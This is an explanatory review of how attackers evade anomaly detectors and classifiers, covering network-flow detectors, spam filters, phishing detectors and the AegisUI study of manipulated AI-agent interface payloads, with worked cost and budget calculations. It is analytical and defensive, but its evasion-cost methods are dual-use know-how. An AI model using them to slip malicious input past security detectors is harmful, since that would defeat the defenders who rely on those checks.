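# How attacker budgets and distance from benign data limit the evasion of anomaly detectors

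## Anomaly detectors and the attacker who tries to evade them

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that departs considerably from some concept of normality, and lists credit card payments, logins and company networks among the things that anomaly detectors monitor every day. In security, defenders build a statistical model from records of harmless, or benign, activity, and the detector raises an alarm when new activity fits the model badly, so it can detect an attack that nobody has seen before.

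Anomaly detectors flag inputs that look unusual, so an attacker can try to make a malicious input look normal. An attacker can run a port scan more slowly, and a thief can use a stolen credit card to buy groceries before buying a television. Changing a malicious input in this way, after the detector is in place, is called evasion. These changes usually have drawbacks for the attacker. The slower scan takes longer, and the thief has to buy groceries he didn't want.

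### From packets to an alarm

Suppose a machine on the internet scans a company's server, trying one port after another to learn which services answer. Each attempt is a tiny connection in which a packet goes out and a refusal comes back. Monitoring software at the edge of the network groups these packets into flows. *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (Wu, Koshovyi and colleagues, 2026) defines a flow as a sequence of packets with the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol. Grouping both directions gives a two-way flow.

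A second program turns the flow into a list of measurements. The most popular is CICFlowMeter, which treats the direction of the first packet as "forward". It calculates more than 80 statistics, including duration, packet count, byte count and packet length, according to *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025). The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) found that 76.5% of the intrusion datasets published since 2020 contain flows, and that 31% of the flow-based datasets it covered were made with CICFlowMeter.

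The port-scan attempt is now a point in feature space, which has one axis for each measurement. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026), the running example here, used a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of labelled traffic from five days. It dropped addresses, ports and timestamps, which left 82 numeric features per flow. A detector computes a single anomaly score from those 82 numbers, with higher scores for flows less like the benign data. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

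The benign region consists of all the points that score below the threshold. *IDSForge* (2026) points out that comparing a score with a threshold defines this region only implicitly, through a function that is hard to interpret. One has to compute a point's score to find out whether the point is in the region.

### How detectors score an input

Detectors that learn from benign data alone differ mainly in what they count as "unlike".

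The simplest method averages the benign training points to get a centre and scores a new input by its distance from that centre. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Network Intrusion Detection using Augmented Negative Pairs* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the standard methods for network traffic. The method works poorly when benign activity forms several separate clusters, because the centre may fall in the empty space between them.

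A one-class support vector machine handles irregular shapes better. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are, to map the data into a higher-dimensional space, then separates the benign points from the origin by the widest possible margin. A closely related method fits the smallest sphere around the benign points while leaving a few outside. Ruff and colleagues note that the two methods are equivalent with the common Gaussian kernel.

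Each tree in an isolation forest picks a feature at random, splits the data at a random value of that feature, and repeats until every point is separated from the rest. An unusual point needs few splits, so a short average path through the trees gives a high anomaly score.

Nearest-neighbour methods score an input by its distance from the closest benign examples. Some variants compare the density of examples around the input with the density around its neighbours.

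An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the input from them. After training on benign data, it usually rebuilds benign inputs better than other inputs, so the rebuilding error serves as the anomaly score. *AegisUI* (2026), which applies anomaly detection to user interfaces in AI-agent systems, compresses 18 features into 8 units. A version with 4 units rebuilt even benign interfaces so badly that the threshold for flagging anomalies became useless.

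A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of benign and malicious traffic. It usually performs very well on kinds of attack it has seen in training. Each of the four classifiers in Zaro's experiment caught at least 99.9% of flows from familiar attack families, although that figure overstates their performance because flows from the same attack session could appear in both the training and the test data. Labels are hard to get because experts have to identify malicious flows one by one. Wilkie and colleagues add that data from one network generalise badly to another, so a classifier for a newly built network starts with nothing to learn from.

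### Setting the threshold

Without examples of attacks, a designer cannot measure how many attacks a given threshold would catch, but can measure how many benign inputs would raise false alarms. Designers therefore choose a false-positive rate, score a set of benign inputs, and set the threshold so that only that share scores higher. Zaro set aside 20,000 benign flows for this purpose and used the 99th percentile of their scores, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. *AegisUI* set its threshold at 0.0874, the 95th percentile of the reconstruction errors on its benign training data, so roughly one benign interface in twenty will raise an alarm.

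Let s(x) be the anomaly score of input x and α the chosen false-positive rate. The threshold t is the score that a fraction α of benign inputs exceed, and the benign region is the set of all x with s(x) ≤ t. Ruff and colleagues describe the ideal benign region as the smallest set that still contains a fraction 1 − α of benign activity. Size matters because a ball large enough to hold every benign point would never raise a false alarm but would also contain many attacks.

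Raising α shrinks the region and leaves the attacker less room, but the volume of benign traffic makes a rate as high as 10% impractical. Zaro's cleaned dataset holds 1.43 million distinct benign flows, so even a rate of 1% would mean more than 14,000 false alarms in five days. Much of the traffic behind such alarms is unusual but harmless. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) observe in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that intrusions often look anomalous, but anomalous traffic need not be an intrusion. Wilkie and colleagues call the false-positive rates of conventional anomaly detectors too high for practical use. The rate can also rise after deployment. When Zaro set thresholds for a 1% rate on earlier traffic and tested three of the supervised classifiers on later traffic, the actual rates were 1.4% to 1.6%.

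A strict limit on false alarms can cause a detector to miss many attacks. At a target of 1%, a flow must score higher than about 99% of benign flows to be flagged. Zaro's isolation forest flagged 61.0% of port-scan flows but averaged only 10.5% over six attack families, and the autoencoder averaged 4.6%. Neither flagged a measurable number of password-guessing flows. Yet a randomly chosen attack flow scores higher than a randomly chosen benign flow nearly nine times in ten. The attacks usually look more unusual than benign traffic, but most don't stand out from the long tail of odd benign flows.

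These figures cast doubt on the claim by Wilkie and colleagues that benign-only detectors catch known and new attacks equally well. Such detectors need no labels for either kind of attack, but their detection rate ranged from zero to 61% depending on the attack family. A supervised random forest still caught 76.2% on average when tested on families that Zaro had removed from its training data.

An attacker doesn't need to disguise an attack that the detector already mistakes for harmless activity, so evasion takes effort only for attacks that the detector catches in their original form.

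### The evasion problem

Call the original malicious input x₀. The attacker wants a changed input x that meets two conditions. It must fall in the benign region, so s(x) ≤ t, and it must still do the attack's work, which we can write as x ∈ W(x₀), where W(x₀) is the set of workable variants of x₀. A scan so slow that it never finishes is outside W(x₀), however innocent it looks. If c(x₀, x) is the cost of turning x₀ into x, the attacker's problem is:

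minimise c(x₀, x) over all x, subject to s(x) ≤ t and x ∈ W(x₀).

The minimum evasion cost, m(x₀), is the lowest cost of any solution to this problem. If no workable variant lies in the benign region, m(x₀) is infinite. The cost might be distance in feature space, money, time or reduced attack effectiveness.

The same problem can also start from a budget B, the most that the attacker can or will spend:

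minimise s(x) over all x, subject to c(x₀, x) ≤ B and x ∈ W(x₀).

An attacker can look for the lowest anomaly score reachable within a fixed limit on changes to the input, or for the smallest change that succeeds. Research on attacks uses both versions. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) calls the first a fixed-budget attack and the second a minimum-norm attack.

Suppose, for example, that the score is the distance from a centre, the threshold is 3, the attack starts at a distance of 10, and each unit of movement uses one unit of budget. If every change leaves the attack workable, the smallest successful change moves straight towards the centre and stops at the edge of the benign region, so m(x₀) = 7. An attacker with a budget of 5 can lower the score only to 5, and the detector still flags the attack. A budget of 8 can lower the score to 2, which evades detection.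 In general, the fixed-budget search can succeed exactly when m(x₀) ≤ B. The survival rate at budget B is the share of detected attacks for which m(x₀) > B. An attack method may do well at one budget and badly at another, so researchers often plot results over a range of budgets.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) posed the fixed-budget version of the problem for classifiers in general in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, and tested it on the detection of malicious PDF files. Their attacker looks for the lowest score within a maximum distance of the original sample, where the distance is meant to reflect the effort of making the change. For a spammer, the maximum might be the number of words that can be altered before the message stops making sense. The attacker seeks the lowest score, rather than one just below the threshold, because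 the defender could catch a sample that barely crosses by moving the threshold slightly.

Biggio and colleagues' method computes the direction in which the score falls fastest, takes a small step that way, and pulls the sample back whenever it strays beyond the permitted distance. This sometimes led into parts of feature space with hardly any training data, benign or malicious, where the classifier's score meant little. They therefore added a term that draws the sample towards regions dense with benign examples. They called it the mimicry component, after an older kind of attack that disguises malicious packets as ordinary traffic.

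That addition matters more against an anomaly detector. An attacker can evade a classifier that draws its boundary around known attacks by moving away from them in almost any direction. A detector that draws its boundary around benign data is meant to force the attacker into the dense region occupied by ordinary traffic. Real detectors may not achieve this. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) cites several recent studies in which autoencoder-based detectors proved open to manipulation.

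Zaro's attacker can change 42 of the 82 features, broadly those that depend on what the attacker's own machine sends and when. It cannot change the server's replies or the protocol fields. Each change has an upper limit, and the altered values must remain possible, so packet counts must be whole numbers and no average can exceed the corresponding maximum.

### Poisoning, and what the attacker knows

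An attacker who can insert records into the training data may shift the benign region to include the attack, which is called poisoning. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency, treats poisoning separately from evasion. Biggio and colleagues exclude it from their problem by allowing changes only to test data. The distinction is worth keeping because m(x₀) measures changes to the attack while the detector stays fixed, so a detector that is extremely hard to evade might still be easy to poison.

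Attackers also differ in what they know. In the white-box case, the attacker knows the detector's features and learned parameters and can calculate exactly how each change affects the score. In the black-box case, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the output. One of Zaro's black-box attacks goes through the changeable features in random order, moves each slightly up or down, and keeps the change if the score drops. This requires seeing the score, which few deployed detectors show to outsiders. Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker between these cases, who knows the features and the type of model but not the trained model. This attacker collects similar data (by listening to network traffic, for instance), trains a substitute, and designs the attack against that. An adaptive attacker is one who knows which detector is in use and designs the attack to evade it, by whatever method.

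m(x₀) does not depend on what the attacker knows. An ill-informed attacker may use more of the budget than necessary or fail to find the change that achieves the minimum, but even full knowledge cannot lower that minimum. So if m(x₀) exceeds the budget, the attack fails even if the attacker has a copy of the detector.

Showing that m(x₀) exceeds the budget is harder than showing that it doesn't. A successful attack proves that m(x₀) is no higher than the amount the attack used, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor. Cinà and colleagues compared two software libraries' versions of the same attack on image classifiers. On a measure of how close each came to the best known result, one scored 90.9% and the other 26%. A tester who used the weaker version would have judged the classifiers much more robust than one who used the stronger version. Only a certificate, a proof that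 no change within the budget works on a given input, removes that doubt.

If a detector catches an attack in its original form, the attacker can evade it only when the smallest successful change, m(x₀), is within the budget B.

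## What it means to be far from benign data

In the simplest version of the evasion problem, cost is distance in feature space, and m(x₀) is the length of the shortest move that takes the attack into the benign region. Researchers measure how far an attack is from benign data in four ways: distance to the centre of the benign data, distance to the nearest benign example, how low the probability density is at the attack, and distance to the edge of the benign region. These measures can rank the same attacks differently, and only the distance to the edge equals m(x₀).

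### Four kinds of distance

The centre of the benign data is the average of its points. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), which compares language models with older classifiers on network traffic, simulates evasion by moving attack flows towards this centre. At strength 0 a flow keeps its original values, and at strength 1 all its changeable features equal the benign average. A strength of 0.5 therefore moves a flow further if it starts further from the centre. The flow may also enter the benign region well before it reaches the centre, or there may be a shorter route into the region in a different direction.

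Comparing averages can also miss an attack. *BARS* (2026), a method for choosing an intrusion detector's features, scores each feature by adding up the gaps between each attack class's average and the benign average. If half the flows in a class have unusually high values and half have unusually low ones, that class's gap may be zero even though every flow is unusual.

The nearest benign example is a better guide to what the detector accepts. If that example scores below the threshold, an attacker who can copy its features exactly will pass too, so the distance to it is an upper limit on the distance to the detector's boundary. The boundary is usually closer, because the benign region extends beyond the recorded examples. A few benign examples do raise alarms, and an attacker who copies one of those will be flagged too.

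Probability density describes how thickly benign points are packed around a location. It ranks points from common to rare but doesn't measure the distance between them, and with many features the ranking can also be misleading. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) discuss the standard example in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. If 82 independent features each have a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with variance 1, density is highest at the centre, yet most points lie about √82, or 9, units away. An input at the exact centre therefore has the highest possible density but resembles almost no real benign input.

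Distance to the edge is a special case of minimal adversarial cost. Lowd and Meek defined this quantity in 2005, and *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) uses this name for it. The minimal adversarial cost equals m(x₀) when every change leaves the attack workable. A feature that must not change can be given an infinite cost.

### An example with two features

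Suppose we describe each flow by two features, its number of packets and its number of bytes, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 in benign traffic. Flows with more packets usually carry more bytes, so we set the correlation to 0.9, and we assume the benign data are Gaussian. The benign points then form a long, thin cloud along the rising diagonal.

The point (2, 2) is a flow with many packets and many bytes, and (2, −2) is a flow with many packets and very few bytes. Both are 2.83 units from the centre, and neither has an extreme value on either feature alone. But (2, 2) lies along the cloud of benign flows, while (2, −2) lies well off to its side.

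The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, captures the difference by measuring distance relative to the benign spread in each direction. Its formula is:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the benign mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. In this example the formula becomes:

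D² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

The standard deviation is 1.38 along the rising diagonal and only 0.316 along the falling one. Dividing the Euclidean distance of 2.83 by each gives a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2). The threshold is about 3.0 (D² = 9.21), which 1% of benign points exceed when the two features are Gaussian. The flow at (2, 2) therefore passes, while the one at (2, −2) raises an alarm.

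The benign region is an ellipse that extends 4.18 units from the centre along the rising diagonal and 0.96 along the falling one. The shortest path into it from (2, −2) runs straight towards the centre and reaches the edge near (0.68, −0.68), after about 1.9 units (2.83 − 0.96).

That route changes both features. To see what happens when the attacker can change only the second, rewrite the formula:

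D² = x₁² + (x₂ − 0.9x₁)² / 0.19

With x₁ held at 2, the second feature must rise from −2 to about 0.8 before D² falls to 9.21. This move of about 2.8 units is about 50% longer than before.

Now suppose the attack works only if the first feature stays at 4. Then x₁² is 16, and the other term in the squared Mahalanobis distance cannot be negative. The distance is smallest at x₂ = 3.6, where it is 4. This is still above the threshold, so changing the second feature cannot evade the detector and m(x₀) is infinite.

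A higher anomaly score doesn't always mean a longer move. The point (6, 6) is an enormous flow whose packets and bytes agree with each other:

| Point | Distance from centre | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to benign region |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0 (inside) |
| (2, −2) | 2.8 | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| (6, 6) | 8.5 | 6.2 | 4.3 |

The detector gives (2, −2) a higher score than (6, 6), and benign density is lower at (2, −2), but (6, 6) must move more than twice as far to evade detection. The benign data vary so little along the falling diagonal that a small move in that direction changes the score a lot.

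The calculation also assumes that each unit of movement in the space where the detector measures distance uses up some of the attacker's budget. This assumption can fail when a neural network computes the features. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) found that altered images could escape a Mahalanobis detector without any larger change to the image.

### Correlations and scales

A detector that ignores correlations needs a larger benign region to keep the same false-positive rate. In the two-feature example, a detector that scored plain distance from the centre would need a circle of radius about 3.6 to let 99% of benign flows through. The circle has about three times the area of the ellipse, and (2, −2) falls inside it, so the attacker could evade this detector without changing anything.

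*XION* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2026) presents a network detector based on these relationships. It learns from benign traffic which features are directly related, predicts each feature from its related ones, and divides the prediction error by the usual error on benign data. In the example, a first feature of 2 predicts a second feature of 1.8, with a usual error of 0.44. The point (2, −2) misses the prediction by 3.8, almost nine times the usual error. In every scenario tested on two public datasets, the detector caught at least as large a share of attacks as an isolation forest. The tests show that ordinary attacks break the relationships between features, but they did not include attackers who know about the detector, so they don't measure how much effort an attacker would need to restore those relationships.

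Plain distance also depends on the units of measurement. If a designer switches a feature from kilobytes to bytes, differences in that feature become a thousand times larger, and the distance depends almost entirely on it. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023) therefore subtracts each feature's median and divides by its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data, before comparing detectors. A few extreme values have little effect on either number. Changing units does not affect Mahalanobis distance, because the covariance matrix changes with them. It also has little effect on an isolation forest, because the forest's random splits fall within each feature's own range.

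Taking logarithms, by contrast, stretches some parts of an axis and squeezes others. Agrahari Baniya, Aryal and KC (2021), in *A Novel Data Pre-processing Technique*, ran an isolation forest on eight datasets after several such transformations. On a breast-cancer dataset, the probability that a random anomaly scored higher than a random normal case was 0.99 with the original values, 0.63 with logarithms and 0.41 with inverses, which is worse than guessing. On satellite data, logarithms raised this probability from 0.66 to 0.76. Designers routinely take logarithms, though most would not use a transformation as harsh as the inverse.

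How a detector measures a feature affects which attacks it catches. Suppose the gaps between benign packets average one second and follow an exponential distribution, so that short gaps are common and long ones increasingly rare. A detector flags gaps where the benign density is lowest, with its threshold set to flag 1% of benign gaps. If it measures gaps in seconds, density is highest near zero, and it flags only gaps longer than 4.6 seconds. If it measures the logarithm of the gap, density peaks at one second and falls off on both sides, so it flags gaps shorter than about 9 milliseconds or longer than about 6.6 seconds. A flood of packets one millisecond apart passes the first detector, but the attacker must slow it about ninefold to pass the second. The first detector catches a scan with five-second gaps, while the second misses it.

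Le Lan and Dinh show that this problem is general. Under weak assumptions, some reversible change of features makes the density the same everywhere, so a density-based detector can't rank inputs. Another change can produce any ranking. This is true even if the density is known perfectly, so better density estimates don't help. A designer who flags low-density inputs therefore relies on a choice of features and scales, and Le Lan and Dinh argue that designers should state the assumptions behind such choices.

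### Long tails and mixed populations

Network measurements rarely have Gaussian distributions. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports skewness between 1.5 and 9.7 for flow statistics, compared with zero for a Gaussian. Most flows are small, and a few harmless ones, such as large backups, are enormous.

These long tails force the designer to set the threshold farther from the mean. A common rule flags anything more than three standard deviations above the mean, which is 0.13% of benign inputs with Gaussian data but 1.8%, about fourteen times as many, with the exponential gaps above. To flag 1% of benign inputs at the upper end, the designer must put the threshold 3.6 standard deviations above the mean rather than the 2.3 that would be enough for Gaussian data, and an attacker can use all of that extra distance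 without being flagged.

*Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025) reports this problem in detecting signalling storms, in which devices flood a mobile network with connection requests. On one measurement, 72.6% of alarms were correct with a three-sigma threshold, compared with 95.7% with a threshold fitted to the tail of the data. According to the study, the three-sigma threshold did worse because it assumes a Gaussian distribution, which underestimates how often extreme values occur.

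Benign data may also contain several kinds of activity. Wilkinson and Thomson (2025), in *What Does Normal Even Mean?*, ran a clustering algorithm on the benign traffic in three intrusion datasets and found three, four and six clusters. The numbers depend on the settings, and a second algorithm found as many as 75 clusters in one dataset. Giving each cluster its own label didn't improve a random forest's accuracy. But the random forest also learned from labelled attacks, and unlike a detector that measures distance from a single centre, it can draw boundaries around separate clusters without being told about them.

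Suppose half of all benign users cluster around −5 on some feature and half around 5, each group with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that scores users by their distance from the overall average of 0 accepts everything between −7.3 and 7.3 at a 1% false-positive rate, and it gives an attack at 0 the lowest possible anomaly score. At the same rate, a detector that models the two groups separately accepts two ranges with a combined width of 10.3 instead of 14.7, and the attack at 0 must move 2.4 units to reach either range.

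Unequal levels of activity among benign users can similarly weaken a detector. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), the isolation forest's performance fell from 0.34 to 0.16 as the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.05 to 0.52 across sets of benign users.

In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in medical monitoring. Their attacker raises the glucose readings of people with diabetes so that a prediction model recommends the wrong insulin dose. They trained a nearest-neighbour detector on all twelve patients in a public dataset. It missed many altered readings for one patient whose glucose was often above 130 mg/dL without any attack, because falsely high readings don't stand out among many genuine high ones. It missed fewer for a patient whose readings were mostly normal.

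Elnawawy and colleagues then trained the detectors on data from only the three patients whose readings the attack affected least, plus simulated attacks. The share of attacks caught rose by 27.8% in relative terms. Training on all twelve patients with the same simulated attacks gave a smaller gain, which suggests that the choice of patients mattered. However, they configured the detectors to treat about half of the training data as anomalous, so the benefit might be quite different at a false-positive rate of 1%.

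### A test on manipulated interfaces

*AegisUI* includes attacks that do serious harm while staying close to benign data in feature space. It covers AI agents that design user interfaces as they run. The agent sends a payload, a structured description of the buttons, forms and data to display, and a program on the user's device draws them. An attacker can follow every formatting rule and still change the payload to put the label "View invoice" on a button that deletes the user's account.

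Uddin and Hajira, who built AegisUI, generated 3,000 benign payloads for five uses, such as booking and online shopping, and made 1,000 malicious ones by altering benign payloads in five ways. Of the 18 features, eight describe the payload's structure, five its wording and actions, three its links to data sources, and two its timing. They trained on 80% of the payloads and tested on the remaining 800, of which 200 were malicious.

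| Attack class | Payloads | What the attacker changes | Random forest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout abuse | 75 | Adds 6–12 layers of containers and 15–40 filler components | Caught every test case |
| Phishing interface | 232 | Adds fields for passwords or card details | Reliable |
| Data leakage | 228 | Connects a display to private data | Good, except where the field name lacks a suspicious keyword |
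| Workflow anomaly | 258 | Moves approvals ahead of the required checks | Middling |
| Manipulative interface | 207 | Puts harmless labels on destructive buttons | Weakest |

The isolation forest flagged only 87 of the 200 malicious payloads. Its reported precision implies 28 false alarms among the 600 benign ones, a false-positive rate of 4.7%. Uddin and Hajira attribute the misses to some attacks lying inside the convex hull of the benign data, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every benign point. Their main example is manipulative interfaces.

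The explanation makes sense for that class. One feature is the number of buttons whose harmless label hides a risky action, divided by the total number of components. The average payload has about 20 components, so one altered button raises the feature by only about 0.05. The structural features hardly change. Layout abuse, by contrast, produces payloads with more than 50 components, while the generator limits benign payloads to 40. Real interfaces may vary more than these synthetic ones, which would bring layout abuse closer to benign data.

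Still, Uddin and Hajira don't report how many attacks of each class the isolation forest caught. They give results by class only for the random forest, and they describe those only in words, except for layout abuse. An attack inside the convex hull can also be detected. In the example with two groups of users, the attack at 0 is inside the hull, but a detector that models the groups separately flags it.

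The autoencoder's results suggest that many of the missed attacks did lie outside the benign spread. Using the same 18 features, it caught 147 of the 200 at a false-positive rate of 6.5%. This slightly higher false-positive rate probably explains only part of the gap between the autoencoder and the isolation forest. The autoencoder was trained only on benign payloads, whereas a quarter of the isolation forest's training data was malicious, which makes attacks look less rare. Widening the autoencoder's narrowest layer from 8 to 16 units let it rebuild malicious payloads so well that they became hard to tell from benign ones.

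Even the random forest, which was trained on labelled attacks, missed 52 of the 200. Most of those it missed were manipulative interfaces or data leaks that changed one or two components. Uddin and Hajira propose computing features for each component rather than averaging over the whole payload. They haven't tested this, but a button labelled "View invoice" that deletes an account should look much stranger when compared with other buttons than when averaged with 19 harmless components.

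## How the attacker's cost and budget are measured

Distance in feature space rarely matches what a change costs the attacker, though it is easy to calculate. A spammer who rewrites an advertisement makes it less persuasive, and a phisher who wants an old web domain has to wait or buy one. Researchers represent these costs with the cost function c(x₀, x). Their choice of function affects which disguise appears to have the lowest cost and how hard a detector seems to evade.

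### The first cost models

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, put a price on each feature change and added up the prices. If Wᵢ is the price of changing feature i from its value in x₀ to its value in x, the cost is:

c(x₀, x) = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ

Leaving a feature unchanged costs the attacker nothing. The attacker gains G when a malicious input passes the detector, and changes features only if the changes cost less than G in total, so G sets the budget. For example, a spammer who expects to earn ten cents from a message won't spend eleven cents disguising it.

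Dalvi and colleagues studied a naive Bayes spam filter, which gives each word points for or against being spam and blocks a message whose total is too high. The spammer wants the set of changes that removes the excess points at the lowest total cost. Suppose a message is 10 points over the limit. One change removes 9 points at a cost of 4, and two others remove 5 points each at a cost of 3 each. The first change removes the most points per unit of cost, but a spammer who starts with it needs a second change, for a total of 7. The other two together cost 6. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method quickly solves every case with thousands of words. Rounding the points makes it manageable, and the slowest version of their program took about half a second per message.

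In these tests, the spammer's budget G was 20. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in one collection before the spammer disguised them. It missed all 481 when each added word cost 1, which let the spammer add up to 20 words, and 477 when the cost depended on length and the budget covered 200 characters. It missed 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, again at a cost of 1 each, because few words have many synonyms.

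These spammers know the filter's exact point values. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption. Their attacker can only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocks. They used a simpler cost function:

c(x₀, x) = a₁|x₁ − x₀₁| + a₂|x₂ − x₀₂| + … + aₙ|xₙ − x₀ₙ|

Here x₀₁ is the original value of the first feature, and a₁ is the cost of changing it by one unit. Removing the product's name should cost a spammer more than removing most other words.

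Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and measured the attacker's cost as the number of words added or obscured. With a list of 23,000 English words, the median disguise took 23 word changes against a naive Bayes filter and 10 against a maximum-entropy filter. At least half of the disguises used at most 17% more changes than the minimum. The search took a median of 261,000 test messages against the first filter and 119,000 against the second, which the cost function doesn't count. A list of only the 1,000 most common words cut the searches to 25,000 and 10,000 messages but lengthened the disguises to 34 and 12 words. These figures also exclude the 16% and 28% of runs in which the attacker never found a single word that changed the filter's decision.

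*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends this result to detectors for which one side of the boundary is a convex region, such as the elliptical benign region in the two-feature example. An attacker who sees only whether an input raises an alarm can still find a way to evade detection at close to the lowest possible cost, and the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of features.

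### Distances and weights

Many later researchers measured the attacker's cost as a standard distance instead of assigning each change its own cost. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016), Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph compare four such distances: the number of features changed (L₀), the total size of the changes (L₁), the straight-line distance (L₂) and the largest single change (L∞).

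Suppose an attack scores 18 points above the threshold, and that lowering four features by one unit each takes 4, 2, 2 and 1 points off the score. The cheapest disguise depends on how the attacker pays:

| What the attacker pays for | Cheapest disguise | Cost | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | Lower any one feature far enough | 1 | Someone who pays per edit, however large, such as a spammer replacing words |
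| Summed change | Lower the first feature by 4.5 | 4.5 | Someone who pays by the unit, such as a scanner who loses a second for every second of delay |
| Straight-line distance | Lower the features by 2.88, 1.44, 1.44 and 0.72 | 3.6 | Someone who finds several small changes easier than one large one |
| Largest single change | Lower every feature by 2 | 2 | Someone who can alter every measurement but must keep each within a tolerance |
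| Summed change, at 8, 1, 2 and 1 per unit | Lower the second feature by 9 | 9 | Someone who finds some features more expensive to change than others |

A budget of 3 is enough in two of these five cases, so a claim that a detector withstands a budget of 3 means little unless it also states the cost function.

The last row illustrates a result by Lowd and Meek. When the score is a weighted sum and each feature has a fixed cost per unit of change, the lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost. Changing the first feature by one unit lowers the score by 4 points but costs 8, so each unit of budget lowers the score by half a point, compared with two points for the second feature.

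This strategy stops working when the feature reaches the end of its range. It can also fail against a detector that accounts for correlations, because a large change to one feature breaks its usual relationship with the others. In the earlier example of packets and bytes, if cost is the total change across features, an attacker at (2, −2) minimizes it by moving both features by 1.32 each, for a total of 2.64. Changing only the second feature would require a change of 2.8.

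Kantchelian and colleagues observe that earlier work mostly used straight-line distance without discussing the choice. This distance suits methods that follow the slope of a score, but few real costs add up as the square root of a sum of squares. For features with only two values, such as whether a message contains a word, the first three distances all rank disguises by the number of features changed. The largest single change is 1 whether the attacker alters one word or a thousand.

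### Prices on steps

A distance also assigns a cost to changes that nobody can make. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) uses a graph instead. Each node is an input that the attacker could produce, and each arrow is a step from one input to another, with its own cost. The cost of a disguise is the sum of the costs of its steps, so m(x₀) is the lowest total cost of any path from x₀ to an input that the detector accepts.

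The introductory example is a detector of automated Twitter accounts that uses an account's age in days and its number of replies. Each step in the graph changes one of these features by 1 and has a cost of 1. The example allows steps that make the account younger, which a realistic graph would leave out. A realistic graph could also assign a higher cost to a day of waiting than to a reply, or measure costs in dollars.

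Uniform-cost search examines the disguises in a graph in order of increasing cost, so the first one that passes the detector has the lowest possible cost. A faster method, A*, also estimates the remaining cost at each node, and its answer is still exact if the estimate is never too high. If either method examines every disguise within the budget and none passes, this proves that the graph contains no successful disguise within that budget, though a real attacker may know a step that the researcher left out.

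### A phishing study that counts time

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, used uniform-cost search on phishing websites, weighting each change to reflect how long it takes. Their data come from a public collection of 11,055 websites, including 4,898 phishing sites. Each site has 30 features, which can be −1 (suggests phishing), 0 (neutral) or +1 (suggests a legitimate site).

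They trained logistic regression, a random forest and two versions of gradient-boosted trees, one of them XGBoost, on three quarters of the sites. Accuracy on the remaining sites ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%. Their figures imply false-positive rates of about 2% to 5%.

The prices fall into three groups:

| Feature group | Examples | One step (−1 to 0, or 0 to +1) | Both steps | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
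| Surface | Where links lead, where forms send data, the security certificate | 1 | 2 | Hours to days |
| Semi-domain | Length of domain registration, presence in Google's index | 3 | 6 | Days to weeks |
| Infrastructure | Domain age, DNS record, visitor traffic | 4 | 8 | Weeks to months |

A change that the phisher can make within a day counts as one unit, and one that takes several weeks counts as four. Allagan and colleagues cite research that found the median phishing campaign lasts under 21 hours and 95% end within 72 hours, so most phishers have no time for the slower changes. Under a second, strict scale, the phisher cannot make any infrastructure feature fully legitimate.

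The attacker can move features only towards +1. This represents a phisher who removes suspicious signs but doesn't add new material to confuse the detector. Allagan and colleagues took 300 phishing sites that all four classifiers had caught and calculated m(x₀) for each, up to a budget of 18.

The median minimum evasion cost was 2 for all four classifiers. Changing one surface feature from −1 to +1 has that cost, as does moving two surface features by one step each. The survival rate, which is the share of phishing sites still detected, fell steeply as the budget increased. At a budget of 1, the three tree-based classifiers still detected more than three quarters of the sites. The reported survival rates were between 22% and 28% at a budget of 2, and 2% or 3% at a budget of 4.

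Allagan and colleagues also summarise each survival curve by its average height between budgets of 0 and 18, but some of their values are too low to fit this definition. Every detected site survives a budget below 1, so the average must be at least 1/18, or about 0.056. They report values of 0.042 to 0.049 for classifiers that use seven surface features. The medians and survival rates are more reliable.

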